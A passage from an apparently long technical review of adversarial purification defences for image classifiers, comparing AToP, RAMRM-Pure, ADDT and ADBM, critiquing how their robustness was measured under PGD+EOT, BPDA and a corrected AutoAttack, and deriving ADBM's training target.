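|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | No | 93.36% | 16.60% | 0.00% |
| Masking | Yes | 93.36% | 91.99% | 36.72% |
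| Noise and masking | No | 84.18% | 55.08% | 70.90% |
| Noise and masking | Yes | 90.04% | 89.84% | 84.57% |
| Full replacement | No | 75.98% | 67.97% | 70.70% |
| Full replacement | Yes | 80.02% | 70.90% | 72.07% |

Without noise, the purifier mostly learnt to undo the attack used in its training. It kept almost all its accuracy under FGSM but lost more than half under PGD. Adding noise to the fine-tuned system raised its accuracy under PGD from 36.72% to 84.57%. This supports Lin and colleagues' view that random damage stops the purifier from specialising in one attack.

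Against PGD, noise improved accuracy more than fine-tuning. Noise added 70.9 points without fine-tuning and 47.9 with it, while fine-tuning added 36.7 points without noise and 13.7 with it. Noise also lowered standard accuracy by nine points, and fine-tuning recovered about six of them. An image that the system mislabels without an attack also counts as a failure under attack, so some of the 13.7 points must come from better image repair in general. With full replacement, fine-tuning improved standard accuracy by 4.0 points and accuracy under PGD by only 1.4.

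In a further ablation that supports this explanation, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the purifier with the classification term on clean images only. That version had the best standard accuracy, while the version fine-tuned on attacked images had the best robust accuracy. The purifier can therefore adapt to the classifier without seeing any attacks, much as the classifiers in the certified defences adapted to denoised images.

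The accuracies under attack are much less reliable than the standard accuracies. With noise and no fine-tuning, accuracy was 55.08% after a single FGSM step but 70.90% after 20 steps of PGD, even though more steps should make an attack stronger. PGD probably did less damage because it tunes its changes closely to the classifier, and noise and repair then destroy the fine detail. An attacker who took gradients through the purifier would look for changes that survive it. A direct attack erased AID-Purifier's apparent gain on CIFAR-10.

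### AToP with a robust classifier

Lin and colleagues also put their fine-tuned GAN in front of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. This combination had higher robust accuracy and lower standard accuracy than the same purifier with a standard ResNet-18. The paper shows these differences in a chart but does not discuss their size.

This comparison shows what a robust classifier adds to the purifier, but the chart has no result for the robust classifier alone, so we can't tell whether the purifier helps it. Using a robust classifier also raised DiffPure's score, but adding DiffPure made that classifier less robust.

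The test was one of the ablations that used BPDA, which probably affects the size of the gain. In Wang and colleagues' tests, BPDA overstated DiffPure's robustness much more with a standard classifier than with a robust one. If the GAN behaves similarly, the robust classifier helps more than the chart shows, though the chart still gives no information about H − A.

### Why AToP left out diffusion models

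Lin and colleagues first tried to fine-tune a diffusion model but gave up because running the whole denoising process for every update took too much computation. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 144 minutes with the diffusion model, about 140 times as long as the 62 seconds it took with the GAN. At those rates, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take five days with the diffusion model and 52 minutes with the GAN.

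Later papers describe this limitation more strongly than the original does. *Robust Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much of the same team, says that AToP "cannot work" on diffusion models because generating the attacked images takes too much computation. *ADBM* then reported a claim that "AToP is ineffective for diffusion models", without giving the reason. The AToP paper makes no such claim. It reports a running time for the diffusion model but no accuracy, so it is not evidence that adversarial fine-tuning fails to make diffusion models more robust.

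The drawback was also avoidable. ADDT and ADBM both train a diffusion model against attacks. ADDT uses Gaussian-like perturbations, while ADBM learns to map attacked images to clean ones.

### AMRM-Pure and RAMRM-Pure

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applied AToP's idea to a different kind of purifier and tested it with PGD+EOT. It used a masked autoencoder (MAE) and MaskDiT, a diffusion model with a similar design, both of which fill in masked patches. Both rely on attention weights, which determine how much each visible patch contributes to a missing one. Small attacks disturb these weights and make the reconstruction noticeably worse.

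AMRM-Pure uses the reconstruction error as a signal. It leaves the model fixed and changes the incoming image in small steps that lower the error:

next x = clip( x − a · sign(∇L_rec(x)) )

L_rec is the reconstruction error, a is the step size, and the clipping limits the total change. This is PGD run to reduce a loss instead of raising it. Its theoretical basis is a lower bound on the reconstruction error that grows with the disturbance in the attention weights. Dou and colleagues treat reducing the error as equivalent to reducing the disturbance, but a one-sided bound doesn't prove that equivalence.

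Dou and colleagues call the fine-tuned version RAMRM-Pure. They add Gaussian noise to the training images, attack the purifier and classifier together, and then fine-tune the purifier on the resulting images, using only the classification error as the loss. Attacking the whole system should give more relevant training images than attacking the classifier alone. However, the method generates all the attacked images before fine-tuning starts, whereas standard adversarial training keeps making new ones as the network changes. The purifier may therefore learn to resist the old attacks while new weaknesses go uncorrected.

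The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a standard WideResNet-28-10. PGD+EOT used 200 steps with 20 runs each.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Standard accuracy | BPDA | AutoAttack | PGD+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | No | 88.57% | 78.89% | 40.65% | 40.53% |
| MAE | Yes | 90.09% | 80.17% | 47.15% | 45.15% |
| MaskDiT | No | 92.03% | 83.44% | 64.97% | 50.57% |
| MaskDiT | Yes | 93.11% | 85.41% | 75.83% | 62.13% |

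Under PGD+EOT, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy by 4.6 points with the MAE and 11.6 with MaskDiT. It also raised standard accuracy slightly, as it did in AToP's tests with noise. On other datasets, fine-tuning with MaskDiT raised robust accuracy by 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, 9.3 on SVHN and 4.6 on ImageNet at 4/255.

These results also help to judge AToP's tests. BPDA missed most of the gain from fine-tuning and overstated robust accuracy by at least 23 points in every row, so AToP's BPDA ablations are a poor guide to the size of its gains. Under AutoAttack, the gains were 6.5 and 10.9 points, close to the PGD+EOT figures. AutoAttack overstated robust accuracy by no more than two points for the MAE, but by about 14 points for the diffusion model. AToP's gains under AutoAttack may therefore be broadly right, although its purifiers add random noise to the image, which makes them harder to attack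 than the MAE.

### How secure the RAMRM-Pure gain is

The gain of 11.6 points with MaskDiT depends heavily on the number of time steps in the purifier:

| Time steps | AMRM-Pure | RAMRM-Pure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 49.27% | 49.22% | −0.05 |
| 20 | 50.41% | 51.34% | +0.93 |
| 25 | 50.57% | 62.13% | +11.56 |
| 30 | 51.69% | 58.22% | +6.53 |

Fine-tuning made almost no difference at 15 or 20 steps, and the main results use 25 steps, where it helped most. If fine-tuning had made the purifier more robust in general, it should have helped somewhat at every setting. It may instead suit the purifier to a particular number of steps, or the attack may happen to work badly at 25.

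The purifier's update gives some reason to doubt the attack's strength. The update uses a sign function, which is flat except at zero, so its exact derivative is zero almost everywhere. An attacker who differentiates the step exactly therefore learns nothing about how the purifier's correction responds to the attack, and the gradient is the same as BPDA's apart from the clipping. A strong attack needs a smooth replacement for the sign function. PGD+EOT did much better than BPDA here, so it must have differed in some useful way, but describing its gradients as exact does not show how strong it was.

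A second attack by Dou and colleagues searches for images that fool the classifier while keeping the purifier's reconstruction error low. It minimises a weighted sum of the reconstruction error and the negative of the classification loss. With 90% of the weight on the classification term, RAMRM-Pure kept 88.27% accuracy. Putting all the weight on that term should give roughly the standard attack, which reduced accuracy to 62.13%. Such a large gap suggests that the combined attack was badly tuned or did not take gradients through the purifier. Dou and colleagues instead conclude that the two aims conflict.

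Their ablation gives a more reliable estimate of what fine-tuning adds. It avoids the sign function by using MaskDiT the way DiffPure uses its diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 42.99% to 47.57%, and the gains on CIFAR-100 and SVHN were also about five points. This is less than half the CIFAR-10 gain in the main results, but it is consistent across the three datasets.

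Some of the benefit is specific to the classifier used in fine-tuning. With a WideResNet-70-16, MaskDiT scored 52.07% before fine-tuning and 63.94% after. A purifier fine-tuned with the smaller WideResNet-28-10 scored 58.37% when tested with the WideResNet-70-16, so about half the gain carried over. This fits AToP's evidence that the purifier learns to produce images that suit a particular classifier as well as to resist attacks.

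Dou and colleagues also compared RAMRM-Pure with robust classifiers, but they used AutoAttack for both. RAMRM-Pure scored more than 12 points above the best robust WideResNet-28-10 in their table, which was trained with a million extra images and scored 63.35%. Under PGD+EOT, RAMRM-Pure scores 62.13%, about a point below that classifier's AutoAttack score. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, it scores 63.94%, compared with the 70.72% that *ADBM* reports for a robust classifier trained on about 50 million generated images. When RAMRM-Pure is evaluated with PGD+EOT, H − P is positive but H − A is not.

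The purifier keeps a large advantage against attacks that the robust classifier did not train on. At an l2 budget of 1, the same robust classifier kept 28.98% accuracy. RAMRM-Pure, although fine-tuned only on l-infinity attacks, kept 69.57% or 75.50% with a WideResNet-70-16. The paper reports both figures for what appears to be the same test.

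## Adversarial training of the diffusion model with Gaussian-like perturbations

AToP used fast purifiers because generating attacks through a whole diffusion model took too long. Liu, Liu and colleagues developed Adversarial Denoising Diffusion Training (ADDT), which trains the diffusion model itself with less computation. It raised DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by six to seven points under PGD+EOT but only two under a corrected version of AutoAttack, and made almost no difference on ImageNet. The idea came from an experiment in their paper, *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*. The experiment suggested that diffusion purifiers are poor at removing attacks and that much of their measured robustness comes from randomness.

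### Giving the attacker the random numbers

The usual attacker knows everything about a purifier except the random numbers it will draw. Liu and colleagues also gave the attacker those numbers. A DDPM purifier draws noise once before denoising starts and again at every denoising step, so they could reveal either set of draws or both. They tested this on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a standard WideResNet-28-10 and a smaller diffusion network than DiffPure's.

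| Random draws the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Noise added before denoising | 45.41% |
| Noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| Both | 16.80% |

The defence lost less than two points when the attacker knew the initial noise, 12 when the attacker knew the denoising noise, and 30 when the attacker knew both. The last loss is far larger than the other two combined, so each source of randomness partly compensates when the attacker knows the other. A DDIM purifier, which adds no noise while denoising, lost nearly all its robustness as soon as the attacker knew the initial noise.

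Nie and colleagues attributed DiffPure's robustness to the initial noise, which they said swamps the attack before the diffusion model removes both. In the known-randomness test, the purifier adds as much noise as before and removes it the same way. The only difference is that the attacker knows the random draws, yet robust accuracy falls by almost two thirds. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from randomness and that the purifier is weak at removing attacks.

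They suggest that each set of draws turns the purifier into a slightly different function with its own weak spots. EOT averages the gradients of many such functions, and the average direction may not harm any one of them much. When they plotted the loss around an image, it rose steeply in the direction found with known draws and much less in the direction found by EOT. Averaging over more runs brought the two directions closer together and lowered accuracy, but each additional run had less effect. An adversarially trained classifier's loss, by contrast, stays fairly flat in all the directions an attacker might choose.

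A separate team, Liu and Wei (2025), got a similar result in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. Their DDPM purifier kept 59.3% accuracy under PGD+EOT and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same random draws. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 29.5%. The ImageNet attacks used BPDA, which works badly on diffusion purifiers, so a better attack might have lowered both figures.

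Liu and Wei also measured how much the weak spots differ between sets of random draws. Attacks computed for two different sets had a correlation of only 0.08, and an attack computed for one set and tested on another left accuracy at 77.4% on CIFAR-10. EOT raised the correlation with the best known-randomness attack to only 0.17.

### What a known-randomness test measures

An obvious objection is that real attackers seldom know the draws. Liu and colleagues reply that an attacker might learn the seed of the random number generator, from which all the draws follow. But an operator can prevent this by using a secure source of randomness, so 16.80% is not the accuracy to expect in normal use. The figure is more useful as a bound. Let ξ be the purifier's draws, δ the change to the image, and L an error score that is 1 if the system mislabels the image and 0 otherwise. Then:

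E over ξ [ max over δ of L(δ, ξ) ] ≥ max over δ of E over ξ [ L(δ, ξ) ]

The left side describes an attacker who sees the random draws before choosing the change, and the right side describes the usual attacker, who has to choose one change in advance. The first attacker can always do at least as well, so accuracy under a perfect attack with known draws would be a lower bound on accuracy against the usual attacker. The accuracy measured under PGD+EOT is an upper bound. For the purifier in the table, the true value probably lies between about 17% and 47%. The lower bound is only approximate, because a better attack with known draws could reduce it.

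The two teams interpret the gap differently. Liu and Wei attribute it to gradient masking, where the defence makes useful gradients hard to find without removing the underlying weakness. They count only the 23.7% as genuine robustness. That seems too strict, since nobody can compute the gradient for draws that have not happened yet, and uncertainty about them is a real obstacle.

Liu and colleagues think the randomness does provide protection. They tested an attacker who knew that the purifier would use one of 128 sets of random draws and who averaged the gradient over all of them. This attack raised the loss far less than an attack on one known set, which they take as evidence that no single perturbation direction works against every draw.

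The experiment does not establish that much, because it used a single gradient step and averaging may be a poor way to find a weakness that many draws share. Wang and colleagues proved that if two groups of draws have different enough weaknesses, an attack on the average can do worse than an attack on one group alone. This would explain why their DiffHammer attack is stronger than PGD+EOT.

An attacker who can submit an image repeatedly also doesn't need to know the random draws. In the same study, 46.3% of the images attacked at 8/255 fooled DiffPure on some but not all of ten runs.

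### How ADDT works

If purifiers are bad at removing attacks, training might make them better. ADDT alternates between two steps. It searches for a harmful perturbation while the diffusion model and a classifier stay frozen, then trains the diffusion model to remove that perturbation along with ordinary noise.

The search needs a fast way to get from a noisy image x′ to a label. ADDT uses the diffusion model's one-step estimate of the clean image:

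P(x′, t) = ( x′ − √(1 − α) · ε_θ(x′, t) ) / √α

Here t is the noise level, α is the corresponding factor from the forward process, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. The frozen classifier C labels this estimate, and the search looks for the perturbation δ that makes the classifier's loss as large as possible:

δ\* = the δ that maximises E[ L( C(P(x′, t)), y ) ]

The search takes five gradient steps, each with fresh noise. A step runs the diffusion network once, whereas an attack on the whole purifier would run it about 100 times.

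Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise, but an adversarial perturbation has a different distribution of values. ADDT therefore uses rank-based Gaussian mapping. It draws as many Gaussian numbers as there are values in the perturbation, sorts both lists, and replaces each value with the Gaussian number of the same rank.

The mapping replaces each value in the perturbation δ with the Gaussian draw of the same rank. For example, if δ is (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, −2.0) and the draws are −0.2, 1.3, −1.1 and 0.4, the smallest value, −2.0, becomes the smallest draw, −1.1, and the full result is (1.3, −0.2, 0.4, −1.1). The mapping keeps the order of the values but not their sizes, so −2.0 no longer stands out. Sorting cannot pass a useful gradient back to δ, so the search computes the gradient for the mapped values and adds it directly to δ.

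The mapped values have a Gaussian distribution, but their arrangement across the image is still not random. That is deliberate, since the arrangement carries the attack. ADDT then mixes the mapped perturbation R(δ) with ordinary Gaussian noise ε:

x′ = √α · x + √(1 − α) · [ √(1 − λ²) · ε + λ · R(δ) ]

λ = 0.03 · √α / √(1 − α), but never more than 0.3

The squares of the two weights add up to one, so the mixture is about as strong as ordinary noise. At t = 100, α is about 0.90 and λ about 0.09. If the ordinary noise in the four-value example is (0.5, 1.0, −0.7, 0.2), the mixture is about (0.61, 0.98, −0.66, 0.10), so the attack changes the noise only slightly. The formula for λ also keeps the perturbation the same size relative to the image, with a standard deviation of 0.03, except at very low noise levels, where the cap applies. On the usual pixel scale from −1 to 1, this standard deviation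 is about half the largest change allowed at 8/255.

Finally, the diffusion model trains to recover the original image:

minimise over θ: ‖ ( √α / √(1 − α) ) · ( x − P(x′, t) ) ‖²

Substituting the formulas for P and x′ shows that this loss is the squared error in predicting the whole noise mixture, including the adversarial part. When λ is zero, it is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model. The classifier helps choose the perturbation but does not appear in the loss, so ADDT trains the model only to recover the original picture, whereas AToP's purifiers could succeed by adding information that helped one classifier.

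On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning took 50 passes through the training data, or 12 hours on four consumer graphics cards. Liu and colleagues describe this as comparable to ordinary adversarial training. Testing was slow by comparison, because a 20-step attack on 1,024 images took another five hours on the same cards. Training draws t from the whole diffusion process, but purification uses only the lowest tenth of the noise levels, so about nine in ten updates train the model on noise levels that the purifier never uses.

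### Results on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy before and after ADDT at 8/255, using a standard WideResNet-28-10 classifier. The shorter PGD+EOT attack takes 20 steps with ten runs per step, and the longer one takes 200 steps with 20 runs per step. The AutoAttack test of DDIM used 100 denoising steps, and the other DDIM tests used ten.

| Purifier | Standard accuracy | PGD+EOT, shorter | PGD+EOT, longer | Corrected AutoAttack |
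|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.26% → 89.94% | 55.96% → 62.11% | 48.93% → 55.76% | 56.25% → 58.20% |
| DDPM | 85.94% → 85.64% | 47.27% → 51.46% | 41.02% → 46.19% | 46.88% → 48.63% |
| DDIM | 88.96% → 88.18% | 43.16% → 47.85% | 36.23% → 41.11% | 40.62% → 44.73% |

Under the longer PGD attack, which is the strongest test in every row, ADDT still gains 4.9 to 6.8 points, with almost no change in standard accuracy.

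The AutoAttack results cast some doubt on the size of the gain. AutoAttack and the shorter PGD attack are about equally strong against the original DiffPure, but AutoAttack is almost four points stronger against DiffPure with ADDT. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the purifier harder to break with short PGD attacks in particular, which would inflate the 6.15-point gain under the shorter attack. The longer attack partly addresses this concern, since it is stronger than AutoAttack on both versions, but it is still a form of PGD. The two-point gain under AutoAttack is small enough to be due to chance.

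Gains against l2 attacks were smaller. At a budget of 0.5, ADDT raised DiffPure's accuracy under the shorter attack from 75.78% to 76.66%.

H − P is positive on these figures, but H − A is probably negative. DiffPure with ADDT scores 55.76% under the longer PGD attack, more than seven points below the 63.38% that Lee and Kim's robust classifier of the same architecture scored under AutoAttack.

Liu and colleagues' best purifier uses EDM, a newer diffusion model, and ADDT raised its accuracy under attack from 62.50% to 66.41%. That is higher than the robust classifier's accuracy, but they measured it with the shorter attack. The longer attack lowered the accuracy of each of the other fine-tuned purifiers by another five to seven points. A similar drop would leave the EDM version near 60%.

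### The error in AutoAttack

While checking their results, Liu and colleagues found an error in the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. AutoAttack tries several attacks on each image and selects which altered image to keep. The original code counts an altered image as adversarial if the defence mislabels it once, which works only if the defence always gives the same answer for the same image.

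Suppose a purifier mislabels a particular unattacked photograph in one run out of ten. If AutoAttack checks the photograph on that run, it records a successful attack and stops without altering the photograph. The final test draws new noise, so nine times out of ten the purifier gets the photograph right and it counts as robust, even though nobody has attacked it. The same happens with weak attacks that succeed once by luck.

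The corrected version tests each candidate 20 times and keeps the one that the defence classifies correctly least often. Its code is in *ADDT/Fixed AutoAttack* (2025), which Liu, Liu and colleagues released with the paper. The table shows its effect on the purifiers without ADDT, at 8/255.

| Purifier | Original AutoAttack | Corrected AutoAttack | PGD+EOT, shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 62.11% | 56.25% | 55.96% |
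| DDPM | 57.81% | 46.88% | 48.63% |
| DDIM | 50.20% | 40.62% | 44.73% |

The correction lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points. AutoAttack's apparent weakness against diffusion purifiers therefore comes partly from how it selects images and partly from the incorrect gradients that Kassis and colleagues found. Either problem may have inflated the published AutoAttack accuracies for randomised purifiers. The corrected attack took nearly 25 hours on the DDPM purifier, about five times as long as the shorter PGD attack.

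### Which part of ADDT helps

Fine-tuning a diffusion model for longer might improve a purifier even without attacks. Liu and colleagues checked this by changing only the perturbations used in training. One version used ordinary noise, and another used perturbations chosen, without a classifier, to increase the reconstruction's pixel error.

| Perturbations in fine-tuning | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|
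| No fine-tuning | 47.27% | 43.16% |
| Ordinary noise only | 47.27% | 41.41% |
| Chosen to increase pixel error | 46.97% | 40.92% |
| Chosen to fool the classifier (ADDT) | 51.46% | 47.85% |

Robust accuracy rose only with perturbations that fool the classifier, so extra training does not explain the gain. Most changes that make a reconstruction less accurate probably have little effect on its label, so learning to remove them does little to help the classifier.

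The rank mapping is less important for robustness. In a further test, Liu and colleagues trained on ordinary l-infinity perturbations without mapping them to Gaussian values:

| Training | DDPM, l-infinity | DDPM, l2 | DDIM, l-infinity | DDIM, l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.27% | 69.34% | 42.19% | 70.02% |
| ADDT with the mapping | 51.46% | 70.12% | 46.48% | 71.19% |
| ADDT without the mapping | 52.64% | 68.55% | 50.49% | 70.31% |

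Without the mapping, the purifiers did better against l-infinity attacks, the type used in training, and slightly worse against l2 attacks. This resembles the narrow protection of adversarially trained classifiers. The mapping seems to trade some l-infinity robustness for broader protection, although the l2 differences are small and the two versions also used different perturbation sizes.

The mapping's clearer benefit is to image quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, so lower is better. It was 3.2 for the original DDPM, 5.2 after ADDT and 13.6 after ADDT without the mapping.

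ADDT also helps when the purifier takes fewer denoising steps. With five steps, it raised DDPM's robust accuracy from 21.78% to 30.27%, twice the gain at 100 steps. But standard accuracy rose even more, from 49.51% to 59.96%, so fine-tuning may simply have produced a model that denoises better in few steps. This is plausible because ADDT trains on one-step reconstructions.

### Other classifiers and larger datasets

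Because the purifier is trained to recover the original image, it should also help classifiers that had no part in its training. With a WideResNet-70-16 behind the DDPM purifier, ADDT raised robust accuracy from 48.93% to 52.54%, a gain of 3.6 points, which is close to the 4.2 points for the WideResNet-28-10 that guided the training. By contrast, only about half of RAMRM-Pure's gain carried over to a different classifier. One diffusion model fine-tuned with ADDT can therefore serve several classifiers, whereas adversarial training of a classifier has to be repeated for each new one.

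Liu and colleagues also tried the purifier with VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B classifiers, all standard models like the classifier that guided the training. They did not test ADDT with a robust classifier, so it is unknown whether a purifier trained this way would still make such a classifier less robust. In Wang and colleagues' test, ordinary DiffPure lowered the AWP classifier's robustness by eight points, a sizeable loss for ADDT to overcome.

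The gains shrink on harder datasets. For the DDPM purifier, ADDT added 4.2 points on CIFAR-10, 3.3 on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On the full ImageNet at 4/255, with a ResNet-101 classifier, robust accuracy rose from 46.92% to 48.02% under the shorter attack and from 35.31% to 35.83% under the longer one. The second gain is about five images in 1,024 and could easily be due to chance.

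Liu and colleagues suggest that ADDT may need larger models and more data on such datasets, as adversarial training of classifiers does. Their ImageNet run was fairly short, with 12 passes through the data to train the diffusion model and eight more for ADDT, so the result is weak evidence that the method cannot scale. No result yet shows that it can. Testing at this size is also slow, since the longer attack on 1,024 images took about seven days on eight graphics cards.

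### ADDT with known draws

The known-randomness test can separate two possible reasons for ADDT's gain. Fine-tuning might make the purifier better at removing attacks, or it might weaken EOT by making the gradients vary more between runs. An attacker who knows the random draws doesn't face this variation, so only better purification should raise accuracy in that test.

Liu and colleagues report that ADDT raised accuracy even when the attacker knew every random draw. Accuracy rose for every number of denoising steps they tried, and most when there were few. The loss around an image also became flatter in the direction of the known-randomness attack. These results are the best evidence that ADDT works as intended, and they do not depend on how many runs EOT averages. The standard tests could still overstate the gain, because they include randomness.

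Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite strategy, adding randomness by giving DiffPure an extra sampling stage that injects more noise during denoising. Without adversarial training, this raised accuracy under the shorter PGD attack from 55.96% to 59.77%. Adding the stage to ADDT raised it from 62.11% to 65.23%. Standard accuracy fell by about four points in both cases.

These gains are hard to interpret because the attack used ten EOT runs throughout, although Liu and colleagues note that more variable gradients need more runs. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear under an attack that averages over more runs.

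In *NADD*, Nguyen and Ta (2026) also add more noise before and during denoising, and correct the image along the way to keep it close to the original. They report 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 under AutoAttack, 2.07 points above the previous best, and say the result does not depend on obfuscated gradients. A known-randomness test would be a good check of that claim, because AutoAttack has overestimated the robustness of other randomised purifiers.

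### What purification does to an attack

Liu and Wei offer an explanation for the robustness that remains when the attacker knows the random draws. They found that DDPM purification moves attacked images further from the clean originals. On CIFAR-10, the average Euclidean distance to the original rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it, because the diffusion model redraws so much of the picture.

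With fixed draws, however, the purifier sends a clean image and its attacked version to nearly the same place. Liu and Wei measure this with a compression rate:

CR = ‖ f(x + η) − f(x) ‖ / ‖ η ‖

Here f is the purifier with its random draws fixed, and η is a small random change. A rate of 0.25 means that purification shrinks the change to a quarter of its size, so the classifier only has to tolerate this smaller change from the purified clean image.

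| Purifier | Steps | Compression rate | Accuracy with known draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 50 | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| DDPM | 100 | 0.231 | 23.7% |
| DDPM | 150 | 0.201 | 35.3% |
| DDIM | 100 | 0.281 | 10.9% |

Stronger compression is associated with higher accuracy across samplers and noise levels. Liu and Wei used the compression rate and the size of the attack needed to fool the classifier to predict accuracies of 26.0% for DDPM at 100 steps and 10.6% for DDIM, close to the measured values. Almost all the compression happens during denoising, since adding the initial noise shrinks the difference between two images by only about a tenth.

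This partly corrects the explanation based on randomness. A diffusion purifier weakens attacks even when the attacker knows every random draw, but not enough at the usual noise level. Its compression is also uneven, mainly removing changes that look unlike natural images and largely preserving those that resemble natural variation. The same measurement could be applied to ADDT with little computation, because it needs no gradients.

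*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, from July 2026, reaches a similar conclusion with a different test. It adds five random patterns to an image, each of which raises or lowers every pixel value by 16/255, and averages ten purifications of each version. It then compares the results with the average purification of the unaltered image. There are three possible labels for each location:

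- **Purified:** the output moves by no more than 2/255 for any of the five patterns.
- **Smooth:** the output always moves by more than that and in the same direction, even though the added changes went both ways.
- **Sensitive:** the output responds in any other way, so an attacker may be able to use the location.

Maps of these labels showed many locations labeled smooth and fewer labeled purified. The paper concludes that purifiers seldom restore the response to the original image and more often push the attack in a consistent direction.

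The method has a weakness with randomised purifiers because all five comparisons use the same average of ten purifications as their baseline. Any random error in that average shifts all five results the same way and can make a location look smooth. In Liu and Wei's CIFAR-10 measurements, purified values varied between runs by about 15/255, which leaves an error of nearly 5/255 after averaging ten runs, more than twice the threshold. The maps of diffusion purifiers may therefore show too many smooth locations, although Liu and Wei's distance measurements support the general conclusion.

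### Evidence against the account based on randomness

The same 2026 paper also provides evidence against the idea that different draws share few weaknesses. It computed attacks through a DDIM purifier with only three denoising steps, then tested them on other purifiers without adjustment. On ImageNet photographs at 4/255, 63.6% of these attacks fooled DiffPure, and the average over eight purifiers was about 79%. The attacker knew neither the draws nor the purifier under test. All the systems used the same standard classifier, which the attacker did know, so some of the shared weakness may come from the classifier. Even so, a single change to an image can work against many draws. The paper did not test ADDT.

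Kassis and colleagues dispute the account more directly. They attribute DiffPure's earlier robustness figures to incorrect gradients and to tests that purified each attacked image only once. Their corrected attack averages over up to 128 runs. In their AutoAttack test, where an image had to survive all ten runs, DiffPure kept 17.19%. That is close to the 16.80% from the known-randomness test, but in the AutoAttack test the attacker gets ten chances with a single image, while in the known-randomness test the attacker tailors the image to one known set of draws.

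Kassis and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues partly over degree. Kassis's group attributes the robustness that DiffPure keeps under majority voting to randomness, because a change to individual pixels may affect only some of the runs. But the group's smooth changes defeated even majority voting, which suggests that such changes affect most runs at once.

Results with fewer denoising steps somewhat support the randomness account. In *ADBM*, cutting the steps from 100 to 10 lowered DDPM's robust accuracy from 45.83% to 41.02%, while DDIM's barely changed, from 41.21% to 41.02%. Fewer steps reduce the randomness in DDPM but not in DDIM. However, DDPM's standard accuracy also fell by almost six points, which could explain the whole loss. The known-randomness test is stronger evidence because it leaves the purifier and its standard accuracy unchanged.

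## Training the diffusion model to map attacked images to clean ones

The adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM) adds noise to an attacked image and trains the diffusion model to recover the clean one, whereas ADDT mixes attacks into the noise that the model learns to remove. In its developers' tests on CIFAR-10, ADBM's robust accuracy was 5.5 points higher than that of a fast version of DiffPure, but a robust classifier alone did 23 points better against the type of attack used in training. In a later independent test, ADBM was less robust than DiffPure. Two faster related methods, OSCP and DBLP, have reported robust accuracy of about 75% on ImageNet, but the figure is probably that high because the attacks in their main tests did not take the purifier into account.

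### The flaw in ordinary denoising

An ordinary diffusion model learns to estimate the noise added to an image. Subtracting a perfect estimate recovers the original image, including any attack it carried.

DiffPure works only to the extent that noise makes attacked images resemble clean ones before denoising. *ADBM* argues that they still differ at the usual noise levels, and that adding enough noise to remove the difference would destroy too much of the image. This may be one reason for the finding in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that purifiers seldom restore the classifier's original response.

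### Deriving the training target

Let x be the clean image, δ the attack and ε Gaussian noise. As before, α_t is the factor by which the forward process has faded the image at step t, and T is the step at which purification stops adding noise. The noised attacked image is:

v_t = √α_t · (x + δ) + √(1 − α_t) · ε

ADBM needs a path that starts at v_T, which is all the purifier has at test time, and ends at the clean image x. It subtracts a growing part of the attack along the way:

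u_t = v_t − k_t · δ, with k_T = 0 and k_0 = 1

The path is easier to read in terms of c_t, the share of the attack that is still present at step t. Writing k_t = √α_t · (1 − c_t) gives:

u_t = √α_t · (x + c_t · δ) + √(1 − α_t) · ε

So c_T is 1 and c_0 is 0. What remains is to choose the values in between. By Bayes' rule, the reverse step from u_t to u_(t−1) is a Gaussian whose mean combines u_t, x and δ. The network can estimate x, but nobody tells the purifier what δ is, so its coefficient has to be zero. With a = α_t / α_(t−1), that condition is:

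a · (c_t − c_(t−1)) / (1 − a) = c_(t−1) / (1 − α_(t−1))

Rearranging it gives:

c_t · α_t / (1 − α_t) = c_(t−1) · α_(t−1) / (1 − α_(t−1))

The product of c_t and the signal-to-noise ratio, α_t / (1 − α_t), is therefore the same at every step. Since c_T is 1:

c_t = α_T (1 − α_t) / [ α_t (1 − α_T) ]

The share of the attack left on the path falls as the image becomes clearer. For the network's estimate to land on x, it has to include the remaining attack in what it subtracts. The training loss is:

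L = E ‖ ε + m_t · δ − ε_θ(u_t, t) ‖², where m_t = c_t · √α_t / √(1 − α_t)

Here ε_θ is the network's output. With δ = 0 this is the ordinary diffusion loss, so training can start from an existing model.

In this example, a pixel on a scale from −1 to 1 has a clean value of 0.20, the attack adds 0.06, and the noise draw is 0.5. T is 100, and α is 0.90 at step T and 0.97 at step 50.

| Step | Attack left | Noisy value | Subtracting only the noise | ADBM's target and result |
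|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.405 | 0.50, giving 0.260 | 0.68, giving 0.200 |
| 50 | 0.017 | 0.300 | 0.50, giving 0.217 | 0.60, giving 0.200 |

At step 100, ordinary denoising correctly estimates the added noise and removes only that, which leaves the attacked value. ADBM includes the attack in its noise estimate as another 0.18 units, so it returns the clean value.

No network could recover a pixel's clean value from that pixel alone, because a value of 0.405 could just as well have come from a clean 0.26. The network has to recognise patterns that attacks share across the image, even though much stronger noise covers them. ADDT and ADBM both include the adversarial part in the training target, but ADBM doesn't use ADDT's rank mapping and gradually reduces the attack along the path.

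### Generating the attacks

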